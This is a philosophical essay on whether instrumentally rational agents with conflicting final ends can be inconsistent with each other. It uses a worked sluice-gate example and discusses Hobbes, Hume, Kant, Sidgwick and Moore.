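# Instrumental rationality with unrestricted ends: whether two rational agents can be irreconcilably at odds

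## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Practical rationality is rationality in what people do and decide, as distinct from what they believe. Almost no one disputes that it includes taking suitable means to one's ends. Philosophers call this part instrumental rationality, and some of them, along with much of social science, treat it as the whole. On that view, two people whose ends clash may share every belief, reason without error and still choose opposite things, and the standard they both meet doesn't determine which of them should give way. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether such people are inconsistent with each other in a sense that reasoning could correct, or merely obstruct each other.

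### Ends, means and two claims about rationality

An end is whatever an agent aims at. A final end is one the agent aims at for its own sake and not as a means to something else. For example, someone may save money to buy a boat, buy the boat to go sailing, and go sailing for no further purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that writers use "end" sometimes for an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The second use is more convenient for describing conflicts between people, since two people can struggle over whether the same room is lit.

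A more important ambiguity is between ends as objects of desire and ends as objects of intention, which Way distinguishes in *Instrumental Rationality*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may, without being irrational, want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see a film's last showing, even though the two desires conflict. But it is irrational to intend to do both while knowing that only one is possible. So a person is under pressure to resolve conflicts among their own intentions. If the same two intentions belong to different people, each person's intentions are consistent. Much of the dispute about rational conflict is over whether anything takes the place of that pressure when the conflict is between people.

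Means include more than tools and causes. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, playing one bar is a means to playing the sonata because it is part of the sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending because it meets a precondition. A means needs only some chance of bringing about the end. The entry illustrates instrumental irrationality with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only way out is through the window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs; his fault is that he doesn't do what he knows he must do to carry out his intention.

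Hardly anyone denies that practical rationality includes taking suitable means to one's ends. Instrumentalism is the stronger claim that practical rationality includes nothing else. It implies that no final end is irrational in itself, an idea usually associated with David Hume, who denied that ends can be contrary to reason. Way warns against confusing instrumentalism with the desire-based view, on which what a person has reason to do depends on what that person desires. One can hold the desire-based view and reject instrumentalism, for instance by saying that wanting to swim for its own sake is already a reason to swim. That would be a reason for a final end, which no rule about means could supply.

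Instrumentalism is hard to state without making it false. Refusing to intend what one believes one ought to do looks incoherent, and so does intending two things that one knows exclude each other, yet neither is plainly a failure to take the means to an end. A sensible defender therefore widens the claim to say that being rational is having attitudes and actions that fit together, with the fit between means and ends as one case. (Whether "rational" should instead mean responsive to reasons is a later dispute.) At first sight, the wider claim does not help resolve a conflict between two people, because it still concerns only the coherence of each person's own attitudes.

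### Ana, Ben and the sluice gate

Ana and Ben live beside a meadow with a sluice gate. Both believe that opening the gate floods the meadow with probability 0.8 and that leaving it shut does so with probability 0.1. Ana wants a wetland and Ben wants pasture. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Ana's assigns 10 to a flooded meadow and 0 to a dry one, and Ben's reverses these numbers.

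The usual rule for choosing an action from these numbers is to maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* treats as the most sophisticated form of the idea that reason serves an agent's given ends. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability they assign to it and adds up the results. They then take the action with the highest total. Opening the gate is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to Ana and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 to Ben. The shut gate is worth 1 to Ana and 9 to Ben.

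| | Chance of flood | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Leave it shut | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Ana rationally chooses to open the gate and Ben rationally chooses to leave it shut. For each of them, the difference in expected utility between opening the gate and leaving it shut is the difference in the chance of a flood, 0.7, times the difference in utility between a flooded meadow and a dry one. This comes to +7 for Ana and −7 for Ben. The exact utilities hardly matter, because each agent's choice depends on which outcome they prefer and not on how strongly they prefer it.

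Their agreement about the facts also contributes to their conflict. Suppose Ben had the mechanism backwards and thought that opening the gate made a flood unlikely (0.1) and leaving it shut made one likely (0.8). Opening would then be worth 9 to him and leaving it shut 2, so he would help Ana turn the wheel. He would oppose her only once his mistake was corrected.

### Four things "inconsistent" can mean

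The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) based his theory of ethics on the difference between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives an example of each. A couple disagree in belief when one thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. Two people who want to dine together disagree in attitude when one wants to go somewhere with music and the other wants somewhere quiet, though neither need be mistaken about anything. The couple's beliefs are a contradiction, which is a pair of judgements that cannot both be true. The diners are in a practical conflict, which arises when two agents' ends cannot both be achieved but no two judgements contradict each other. Stevenson added that people disagree only if someone wants or needs the difference resolved. Practical conflict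 doesn't require this. Ana's and Ben's ends conflict even if they have never met, because the meadow cannot be both wet and dry.

So Ana and Ben are in practical conflict, but it is less clear whether they also contradict each other. Their sums do not, because "opening is worth more to Ana" and "leaving it shut is worth more to Ben" are both true, and Ana and Ben can each believe both. They may contradict each other if Ana thinks the gate ought to be open and Ben thinks it ought not. Tersman (2022), writing on moral disagreement, describes two ways to understand such a dispute. On the first, the parties give opposite verdicts on a single proposition, as they might over whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old, and one of them must be wrong. On the second, held by philosophers who deny that moral convictions are beliefs, the parties have opposed attitudes, which can clash without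 either being false. A third possibility is that "ought" is only short for "would serve my ends", in which case the two remarks conflict no more than "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" do when they come from different people.

Much depends here on whether Ana's reason is agent-relative or agent-neutral. A reason is agent-relative if its statement refers back to the agent who has it, and agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone to bring about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of someone who has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. The reason is agent-neutral if all that counts is that the call would make somebody happy, since making a stranger happy would then count just as much. It is agent-relative if it counts that the person is the caller's own friend.

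If Ana's reason for opening the gate is that it would get her the wetland she wants, Ben can accept all of that and still keep the gate shut. If her reason is that wetlands are worth having, regardless of who wants them, then it is a reason for Ben too. He may think the case for pasture outweighs it, but he contradicts her if he says there is no such reason. Utilities of 10 and 0 are consistent with either kind of reason, so a charge of contradiction needs an argument beyond the numbers.

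Agent-relative reasons can be unselfish. A promise to drive someone to the airport gives the promiser such a reason, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that reason would remain even if breaking the promise led five other people to keep theirs. Agent-relative reasons can also apply to everyone. "Everyone has reason to promote their own happiness" is a universal principle, so if it is true, it applies to both Ana and Ben, but it can still give them reasons to pursue conflicting aims.

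Joint loss is a different problem, in which each agent acts rationally but both end up worse off, by their own standards, than they could have been. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. With the payoffs in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two rational players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

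At the sluice gate, by contrast, Ana and Ben never both miss a better outcome. The usual test is Pareto optimality. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls a combination of the players' strategies Pareto optimal if no alternative leaves everyone at least as well off and someone better off. If p is the chance of a flood, Ana's expected utility is 10p and Ben's is 10(1 − p), which always sum to 10. A half-open gate or a coin toss only changes p, so neither can gain without the other losing the same amount. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal.

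The figure of 10 depends on the choice of utility scales, which is arbitrary. Tripling all of Ben's numbers would change none of his preferences, but the sums would then be 14 for the open gate and 28 for the shut one. A forum post, *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, argues that what matters in such games is that the players' preferences run exactly opposite, so that no outcome is better for both, and that a constant sum is just one convenient way to represent this. Game theorists use the broader term "strictly competitive" for two-player games of pure opposition, and *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that every zero-sum game is strictly competitive.

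A small change is enough to introduce joint loss. Suppose a coin toss decides who controls the gate. The toss is worth 4.5 to Ana and 5.5 to Ben on average. Each may also post a guard, which lowers their own payoff by 1. A lone guard wins control outright, while two guards cancel out and leave the decision to the coin. Ana does better with a guard whether Ben has none (7 against 4.5) or has one (3.5 against 1), and so does Ben (8 against 5.5, or 4.5 against 2). Both therefore post guards and end up with 3.5 and 4.5, each 1 less than if neither had posted one. Their ends are the same as before, but the struggle for control now lowers their payoffs.

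Lasting divergence is opposition that would survive full information and faultless reasoning. Stevenson argued, according to an Oxford University Press summary, that conflicts of attitude may remain unresolved even when people agree perfectly about the facts. Ana and Ben agree on two probabilities, but not on all the facts. If Ben wants pasture only for the income, news of a generous payment for wetlands could change his mind. If pasture is a final end for him, it is much harder to say what information could do so, but that doesn't prove that nothing could. The example therefore leaves open whether their divergence would last.

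Solving one of these problems can leave the others unchanged. An enforceable ban on guards would leave Ana and Ben each a point better off, but they would still want opposite things for the meadow. Ben might also come to accept that wetlands are worth having but still want pasture, which would remove the contradiction without settling the dispute over the gate.

### What follows if instrumentalism is true

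Philosophers have given instrumentalism so much attention because it has implications for morality as well as for small disputes like the one over the meadow. If practical rationality consists only in taking suitable means to one's ends, then, as Way puts the point, it is rational to be moral only when being moral is a good means to those ends. Suppose Ben has promised Ana that he will open the gate, but keeping his promise would serve none of his ends, because he does not care about Ana, his reputation or promises. According to instrumentalism, he is not irrational in breaking it. The modest claim does not imply this, since it allows that his choice may be irrational on some other ground.

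The British philosopher Philippa Foot accepted a conclusion of this kind in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She argued that moral rules apply to people whatever they want, but so do rules of etiquette, and nobody supposes that a person who ignores etiquette must be irrational. Irrational actions in some way defeat the agent's own purposes, and immoral actions need not. The man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Foot thought people could care about the suffering of others for their sake, without needing a command of reason to be charitable. Her argument concerned those who do not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) records that she revised her position on whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons.

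The inference is short and hard to fault. Cases where acting morally does not serve the agent's ends seem easy enough to imagine, and Ben's promise looks like one, so one cannot easily block the inference by arguing that acting morally always serves those ends. Anyone who still wants to call the villain irrational has to reject instrumentalism, by showing either that a rational agent cannot have certain ends or that being rational takes more than fitting means to ends.

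## Hobbes, Hume and Kant on conflicting ends, 1651 to 1788

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the civil wars. In *Leviathan* (1651), he treats reason as a way of working out consequences and finds no fault with desires as such, but he still argues that nearly everyone has good reason to keep the peace. David Hume later argued that reason cannot find fault with ends at all. Immanuel Kant replied to views of this kind that reason has its own law, which limits the ends anyone may pursue.

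### Hobbes on private appetite and the need for a judge

In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes desire as the small beginning of a movement towards something, and aversion as the beginning of a movement away from it. People call whatever they desire good. The word is always relative to the person using it, and the things themselves provide no "common Rule of Good and evill". Because people's bodies are constantly changing, Hobbes thinks that even one person won't always want the same things, and that it is much less likely that all people will want the same things.

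If Ana only expresses what she wants when she calls wetlands good, Ben does not contradict her by calling pasture good. Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes understands "good" this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, most take him for some kind of relativist or subjectivist, but others attribute to him a divine command theory or rule-based egoism. On the majority reading, private judgements conflict only in practice. In the fifteenth chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes still considers this serious, because such differences lead to disputes and eventually to war.

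He explains how in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*. Because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others, people are roughly equal and have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing and can't both have it become enemies, so agreement about what is good does not prevent conflict. They fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. The fight for safety draws in even people who would have been content with little. Since some of their neighbours enjoy conquest, they cannot survive for long by staying on the defensive, and it is reasonable to strike first. The example of Ana's and Ben's guards has the same structure, though Hobbes's people stand to lose farming, building, learning and their lives.

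Hobbes gives his remedy in the fifth chapter, *Of Reason, and Science*, where he compares reasoning to book-keeping. People make mistakes in arithmetic even though arithmetic itself is infallible, and the approval of many people doesn't make a total right. When two people dispute an account, they must therefore agree to accept the reason of some arbitrator as right reason. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. He criticizes people who demand that "right reason" settle a dispute when they mean their own reason, and compares them to a card player who, after trump is turned, wants to use as trump whichever suit he holds most of.

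The comparison is imperfect because a disputed account has a correct total, which the arbitrator may get wrong. If Hobbes is right about the word "good", Ben could lose a dispute over whether wetland or pasture is better without having been mistaken about anything, because the question has no correct answer. The arbitrator's decision would then become the common rule only because the parties had agreed that it should.

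Hobbes adds conditions that make an arbitrator acceptable. The parties must bind themselves to the verdict in advance, and the arbitrator may not be a party to the dispute or stand to profit from one side's winning. Where people can neither divide a thing nor use it in common, Hobbes says they should draw lots for it, or take turns and draw lots for the first turn. The meadow is such a thing, so his rule here amounts to a coin toss with no guards. This would leave Ana and Ben each a point better off than posting guards did, although whoever loses the toss still wants the gate.

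### The Fool and the sovereign

Each of them could do better still by agreeing to the toss and then secretly posting a guard. Hobbes attributes this reasoning to a character he calls the Fool, who grants that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks why it should be against reason. Since everyone is responsible for their own preservation and contentment, it seems reasonable to the Fool that people should keep agreements when doing so benefits them and break them when it doesn't, especially when the gain would put them beyond retaliation. By this reasoning, an heir who kills his father for the crown may be unjust, but he has done what best serves his ends.

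Hobbes limits the Fool's question to cases where the other party has already performed or some power can enforce performance. When neither party has any security that the other will perform, their promises don't bind, and someone who keeps them anyway only makes himself prey to others. Hobbes then argues that an action that foreseeably tends to one's own destruction does not become reasonable because a lucky accident makes it turn out well. He adds that nobody can survive in a state of war without allies, and a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or remain in an alliance only if the others misjudge him, which he cannot reasonably count on. Trying to seize a crown is also unreasonable, because the attempt will probably fail and success would teach others to try the same.

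This reply accepts the Fool's standard. Hobbes takes "against reason" to mean against the person's benefit, so he has to show that breaking faith can be expected to leave the person worse off, which depends on the odds. Suppose an undetected breach gains the Fool 1 and detection, followed by expulsion, loses him 100. The breach then has a positive expected value whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 101. Hobbes can say that people overrate their own secrecy and that no gain compensates for a serious risk of death. That is a good case for caution as a policy, but it doesn't cover the rare breach that really is safe. The philosopher David Gauthier later tried to solve this problem by asking which dispositions, rather than which single acts, serve an agent best.

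Under a sovereign, people have fewer chances to break agreements safely. Hobbes says agreements hold only if some power threatens a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, refusing to cooperate always gave a player 1 more than cooperating. A fine of more than 1 for refusing, if it is sure to be imposed, therefore makes cooperation the better choice for both. Each can then get 3 instead of 1, which removes the joint loss.

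It is less clear what happens to the conflict of ends. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the seventeenth chapter, Hobbes describes people conferring all their power on one man or assembly that can "reduce all their Wills, by plurality of voices, unto one Will". Their wills can agree in his sense while their ends still conflict. Desires and fears about an action come and go while a person deliberates, and Hobbes calls the last one before the action the will. A threat adds a fear to the sequence. If a heavy fine scares Ben away from the gate, his last appetite is to leave it alone, and his will now agrees with the sovereign's, though he wants pasture as much as he did before.

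Some ends disappear once people are safe, such as a man's desire for power over his neighbours when he wanted it only because he feared them. But Hobbes gives no sign of expecting final ends to converge. In the eleventh chapter, he denies that there is any utmost aim or greatest good in which desire could come to rest, and observes that needy and ambitious men are inclined to keep the causes of war going. He relies instead on peace as a shared means. Everyone, he claims, agrees that peace and whatever leads to it are good, because war destroys lives and peace preserves them. Yet when he argues against showing contempt, he remarks that most men would sooner risk their lives than go without revenge. For anyone who puts revenge ahead of safety, peace may be a poor means. The sovereign can still punish such a person, but punishment doesn't show that they are unreasonable. So the sovereign mostly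 suppresses the effects of the conflict. In the twentieth century, how fear and advantage alone could hold together people with unrelated ends became a central question for the sociologist Talcott Parsons.

### Hume on why ends cannot be contrary to reason

Hobbes largely assumed that reason works out consequences while desire sets the ends. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he says that reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum alone would not move him to act. Likewise, knowing that one event causes another does not move someone who cares about neither. Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action. Nor can it prevent one, because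 only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion, and reason alone supplies no impulses.

Another of his arguments bears more directly on whether two people's ends can contradict each other. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can be contrary to truth or reason only if it represents things as being a certain way, because contradiction is a disagreement between a copy and what it copies.
2. A passion is an "original existence" and is not a copy of anything. Being angry, Hume says, no more refers to some other object than being thirsty does, or being more than five feet tall.
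3. So no passion can be contrary to truth or reason.

The second step looks wrong as Hume states it, since people are usually angry *at* someone. But he could concede this and keep most of the argument. Ana's desire has an object, a flooded meadow, but it doesn't represent the meadow as already flooded, so a dry meadow frustrates the desire without making it false. A more serious objection is that wanting something might involve seeing it as good. If so, the desire could misrepresent its object. Hume's argument works only if wanting doesn't involve this, and the comparison with thirst doesn't show that.

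Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases: when it depends on something that doesn't exist, and when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the fault is strictly in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it tastes good, for example, stops longing for it when they learn that it tastes bad. If there is no mistake of either sort, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. Hume therefore finds nothing contrary to reason in wanting the whole world destroyed rather than having a finger scratched. He immediately says the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so his argument gives no special support to selfishness.

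So Ana's and Ben's desires, if they rest on no mistake, contradict neither the facts nor each other. But Hume says the same about preferring what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good, which makes it difficult to count him as an instrumentalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard read him as denying practical reason altogether. On their reading, only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable. Intentions and actions, like passions, are original existences, so failing to take the means to one's ends cannot be contrary to reason either. Hume would then recognise no requirement to take the means, and so would not be an instrumentalist.

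There is independent evidence that Hume's two cases make a poor theory of instrumental rationality. The man who sings on the windowsill of the burning hotel has no false belief that Hume could criticize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the reverse case, a driver who intends to reach Memphis and stays on a road that he wrongly believes goes there. His intentions and beliefs are still coherent.

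Kieran Setiya is among those who reject the sceptical reading, and a reply to it can be drawn from the *Treatise* itself. Hume uses "reason" narrowly, for the faculty that discovers truth and falsehood, so an action that isn't contrary to reason may still fail some other standard. He praises "strength of mind", by which he means that calm passions, such as the general desire for one's own good, prevail over violent ones. In another section, *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he counts prudence and industry as merits, and irresolution and bad management as defects. So he can criticise the man on the windowsill for a defect of character, though not for offending against reason. This seems enough to show that Hume had standards for conduct, but it doesn't make him an instrumentalist, since these standards are no more about fitting means to ends than about kindness. On either reading,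 two people with opposed final ends may both be free of any fault of reason.

### The general point of view

Hume did think that people could overcome some of the clashes between their standpoints. He starts from sympathy, in which feelings pass from one person to another, much as the motion of one string passes to others tuned to the same pitch. He argues that people approve of a character because sympathy lets them share the pleasure it gives others. He recognises the objection that sympathy is stronger towards friends than strangers and towards compatriots than foreigners, yet people judge the same qualities equally virtuous in China and in England.

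Hume answers that people correct for their position. If people judged characters only from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another in conversation, and each person's verdicts would change with circumstances. So people learn to judge from "steady and general" points of view, by considering how a character affects the person who has it and those who deal with that person. In Hume's example, a diligent servant may arouse warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a history book. The master still doesn't call the servant the better man, because he knows that he would admire Brutus more if Brutus were as close to him as the servant is. People make the same correction when they say that a beautiful face is no less beautiful at twenty paces.

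In Hobbes, the parties stop relying on their private judgements by agreeing on a judge. In Hume, people instead imagine a different viewpoint because they need to talk to each other, and this works only because they have feelings that respond to the change. Reason helps them work out what they would feel from that viewpoint, but the approval itself comes from what Hume calls a moral taste. When people say that reason requires impartiality, he thinks they are calling a calm passion, based on a distant view, reason. On his account, a person with no sympathy could learn which characters others call virtuous and make no mistake by not caring.

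Even in people with normal sympathy, the correction may change only what they say. Hume writes that experience teaches them to correct their feelings, "or at least" their language, where the feelings prove stubborn. His examples show how little may change in practice. A man may dislike a house because it is inconvenient for its owner, yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. People may find an enemy's fortifications beautiful and still wish them destroyed. (Hume also says that the common standpoint outweighs private interest "even in practice", which is hard to reconcile with these examples unless he means that it sometimes does.) Ana and Ben could therefore agree entirely about each other's characters, and Ana could excuse Ben for opposing her, as Hume expects people to do when the opponent's own interest is at stake. Their moral verdicts would then no longer contradict each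 other, but they would still want opposite things for the meadow.

Hume observes that a single act of justice may do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one, while the whole scheme of justice benefits everybody. In his account, people established such schemes by convention for that benefit, and later came to approve of them morally out of sympathy with the public interest. As in Hobbes, the shared benefit gives people with different ends a reason to want common rules, but it doesn't make their ends the same.

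### Kant's two kinds of imperative

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that nothing built on feeling could provide a law that holds for every rational being. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an action as a means to something one wills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking the entrance test if one intends to go to law school; someone who gives up law school can ignore the instruction. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help a person who is drowning nearby, applies to one and gives one a reason to act whatever one's ends are.

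Hypothetical imperatives are the part of reason that instrumentalists accept. Kant thought their authority needed little explanation, because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means, so far as reason governs what they do. Korsgaard finds a deeper account in his mature work, on which willing an end already commits the agent to the means. Hypothetical imperatives apply regardless of what the end is. In Kant's example, a doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill one are under the same requirement. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wide-scope interpretation, the requirement is to take the means *or* give up the end, so it never requires the poisoner to go ahead, but only a categorical imperative could require him to stop.

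### Francis, Charles and Milan

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that no principle that starts from a desired object can be a categorical imperative, which he also calls a practical law. People learn from experience what pleases them, and it varies. Anyone who acts on such a principle is pursuing their own happiness, and "happiness" is only a general name for whatever each person enjoys. He adds that even if everyone enjoyed exactly the same things, their agreement would be an accident and would not amount to a law. So persuading Ben to like wetlands would end the quarrel without giving either of them the kind of reason Kant is looking for.

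Kant gives the example of Milan in the remark to his third theorem. He says some intelligent people have taken the desire for happiness to be a universal practical law because everyone has it. He thinks such a law would produce the opposite of harmony, since each person's will would have a different object, that person's own welfare. These objects may coincide by chance, but they needn't. He compares the supposed harmony to a pledge attributed to Francis I of France, who said that he too wanted what his brother the emperor Charles V wanted, which was Milan.

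The joke depends on not saying who is to have Milan. Francis and Charles each want it for themselves. Their maxim, the principle each acts on, has the same wording for both but refers to whoever adopts it, so universal adoption gives them incompatible aims. This is a practical conflict and not yet a contradiction, because "Francis would be happier with Milan" and "Charles would be happier with Milan" can both be true. Kant goes further and says that the maxim and its purpose would be completely destroyed. That seems too strong, because Francis gets what he wanted if he wins the war. The pursuit of happiness defeats itself for everyone only if the war ruins them both. Kant has shown that this maxim can't be a law if a law has to bring the wills of those who follow it into harmony. An egoist can accept this and reply that he wasn't looking for such a law.

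Later in the same chapter, Kant describes a contradiction that is "not merely logical" but practical. It arises between the principle of morality and the principle of private happiness when someone makes happiness the supreme principle, though a reader could easily think he means the two monarchs. His example is an acquaintance who explains that he bore false witness out of a sacred duty to consult his own happiness, and who is proud of how well he has protected himself against detection. Kant expects the listener to laugh at him or recoil. Both principles are meant to govern the same will, so they would conflict even if nobody else wanted what the liar wanted.

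### The universal-law test as a limit on ends

Kant's own candidate for a law is to act only on a maxim that could also hold as a law for everyone. He applies this test to a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. To find out whether he may keep it, he asks whether a law could allow everyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove was made. He sees at once that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no deposits.

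The man may still want to be rich. The test rules out a way of pursuing that end. In this sense, Kant says, the form of law limits the matter of the will, his term for what a person wants. The form of law can also add to what a person wants. I may make my own happiness my end, but I can turn this into a law for everyone only by including the happiness of others. Kant insists that this requirement doesn't rest on natural sympathy, since he can't assume that every rational being feels it. Here he differs from Hume, for whom the argument could not have reached a person without sympathy.

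Kant does not justify the test by deriving it from anything more basic. He calls people's consciousness of the law a "fact of reason", and supports this with a story about a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone honourable. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, and Kant thinks the man knows this because he knows that he ought to. Many readers will recognise this experience, but Hume could describe it as a calm passion opposing a violent one, and the story doesn't show which of them is right.

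A further objection, associated above all with G. W. F. Hegel, is that the test is too formal to select among ends. A world without deposits involves no contradiction, so the deposit case seems to work only for someone who already thinks deposits should exist. Kant's defenders reply, persuasively, that the contradiction is in the man's own plan, because he means to profit from people's trust in unrecorded deposits while willing a law under which nobody would make one. People would presumably start to insist on receipts, so deposits might survive, but not the unrecorded kind he hoped to exploit. The test therefore has some content whenever a plan works only because most people don't follow it.

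The result still depends heavily on how the plan is described. If everyone adopted a maxim of keeping deposits in some very unusual set of circumstances, trust might survive, and Kant's rule by itself doesn't determine how much detail a maxim may include. A bigger limitation is that the test can't settle some conflicts in which no one exploits anyone. If Ana's maxim is to preserve wetlands where she can, everyone could act on it without defeating its purpose, and the same is true of Ben's maxim of preserving pasture. Both maxims pass, but Ana and Ben still conflict over this meadow. The test would forbid Ben to promise Ana that he'll open the gate when he doesn't intend to, but it doesn't determine whether the gate should be open.

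The requirement to include other people's happiness doesn't settle the matter either. Kant doesn't ask anyone to add up utilities, but suppose Ana and Ben did, counting each other's satisfaction equally with their own. The two options tie on the original numbers, and the gate stays shut if Ben's scale is tripled, but the form of a universal law doesn't determine which scale is right.

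## Whether rational egoism contradicts itself: Sidgwick, Moore and their critics, 1874 to 1970

Kant argued that the pursuit of one's own happiness cannot be a law that brings people's wills into harmony, but an egoist could accept this and remain an egoist. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) conceded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the egoist's principle is as reasonable as any in ethics, which troubled him because he found an opposing principle just as reasonable. His former student G. E. Moore (1873–1958) replied in "Hedonism", the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that egoism is not even consistent. If Moore was right, two egoists who fight over Milan have both made a mistake in reasoning.

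Rational egoism is the thesis that each person ought to pursue their own greatest happiness, and nothing else, as a final end. It differs from instrumentalism because it prescribes an end. Hume's example of a man who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness shows the difference. The man breaks no rule about means, but an egoist has to call him irrational. Like the rule "promote your own ends, whatever they are", egoism applies to everyone in the same words and can still set people against each other. Any argument that egoism contradicts itself for that reason would also count against the other rule.

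### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick searched common moral opinion for principles that seem true as soon as one understands them clearly. One principle he kept was the axiom of prudence, that one ought to aim at one's own good on the whole, giving equal weight to equal amounts of it whenever they come. He thought that egoism, as people commonly accept it, implies this axiom. He based utilitarianism on another axiom, rational benevolence, which requires each person to give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about. According to Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, Sidgwick derived this axiom from the premises that no individual's good matters more, from the point of view of the universe, than the equal good of another, and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally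 and not merely at a part of it.

Sidgwick also argued that happiness, a surplus of pleasure over pain, is the only ultimate good. Prudence then requires people to pursue their own happiness, and benevolence requires them to pursue everyone's. Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, gives a case in which the two require different acts. Bloggs has some medicine, which he has promised to Jones. He then catches a mild form of an illness that Jones has badly, and Jones has no power to harm him if he breaks the promise. Suppose that without the medicine Bloggs would suffer 10 units of pain and Jones 50. Utilitarianism requires Bloggs to hand over the medicine, because that leaves 10 units of pain instead of 50. Egoism requires him to keep it, because he would then suffer nothing.

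Sidgwick looked for a way to make the two principles agree in practice. Bloggs might care so much about Jones that helping him was the happier choice, but Sidgwick doubted that even very sympathetic people would always gain by risking their lives for others, who may well be strangers. He thought social pressure was no more reliable, because the public disapproves of people who break accepted rules even when utilitarian duty requires it. A God who rewarded utilitarian conduct would make the principles agree, but Sidgwick found no self-evident reason to believe that God does so. He helped to found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882, partly in the hope of finding evidence for life after death, but found none.

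Sidgwick called the result the dualism of practical reason. In *Methods of Ethics* he describes it as "a fundamental contradiction" and "the profoundest problem in Ethics", phrases that Roberts quotes together in *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*. According to Harrison's *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, Sidgwick confesses at the end of the first edition that his whole work is a failure.

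This is a conflict within one person, who accepts two principles and cannot follow both. Bloggs would face it even if Jones were a baby with no aims. If Bloggs and Jones were both consistent egoists, neither would face it, because each would have a clear answer about what to do. Bloggs would keep the medicine and Jones would try to take it, so they would be in a practical conflict, like Francis and Charles over Milan. The God Sidgwick hoped for would have resolved both conflicts. If each person's greatest happiness always lay in doing what was best for everyone, Bloggs could follow both principles with the same act, and two well-informed egoists would agree that Jones should have the medicine. Their final ends would still differ, but would never require opposed actions.

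Sidgwick's word "contradiction" is puzzling because no fact about God could reconcile two propositions that cannot both be true. Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, tries out several formulations. If the utilitarian holds that *only* the general good gives anyone a reason to act, and the egoist holds that *only* the agent's own good does, they contradict each other even in a world where the same act always serves both. In another formulation, the strength of a person's reason for an act is proportional to what the act contributes to the general good, and also proportional to what it contributes to that person's own good. Both claims can be true if the two contributions always rise and fall together, which is roughly what Sidgwick wanted God to ensure. Skorupski objects that these proportionality claims leave out what makes something a reason. If the claims are only that the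 general good gives a reason and that one's own good gives another, they don't contradict each other and God isn't needed, since a person can have both reasons and weigh them.

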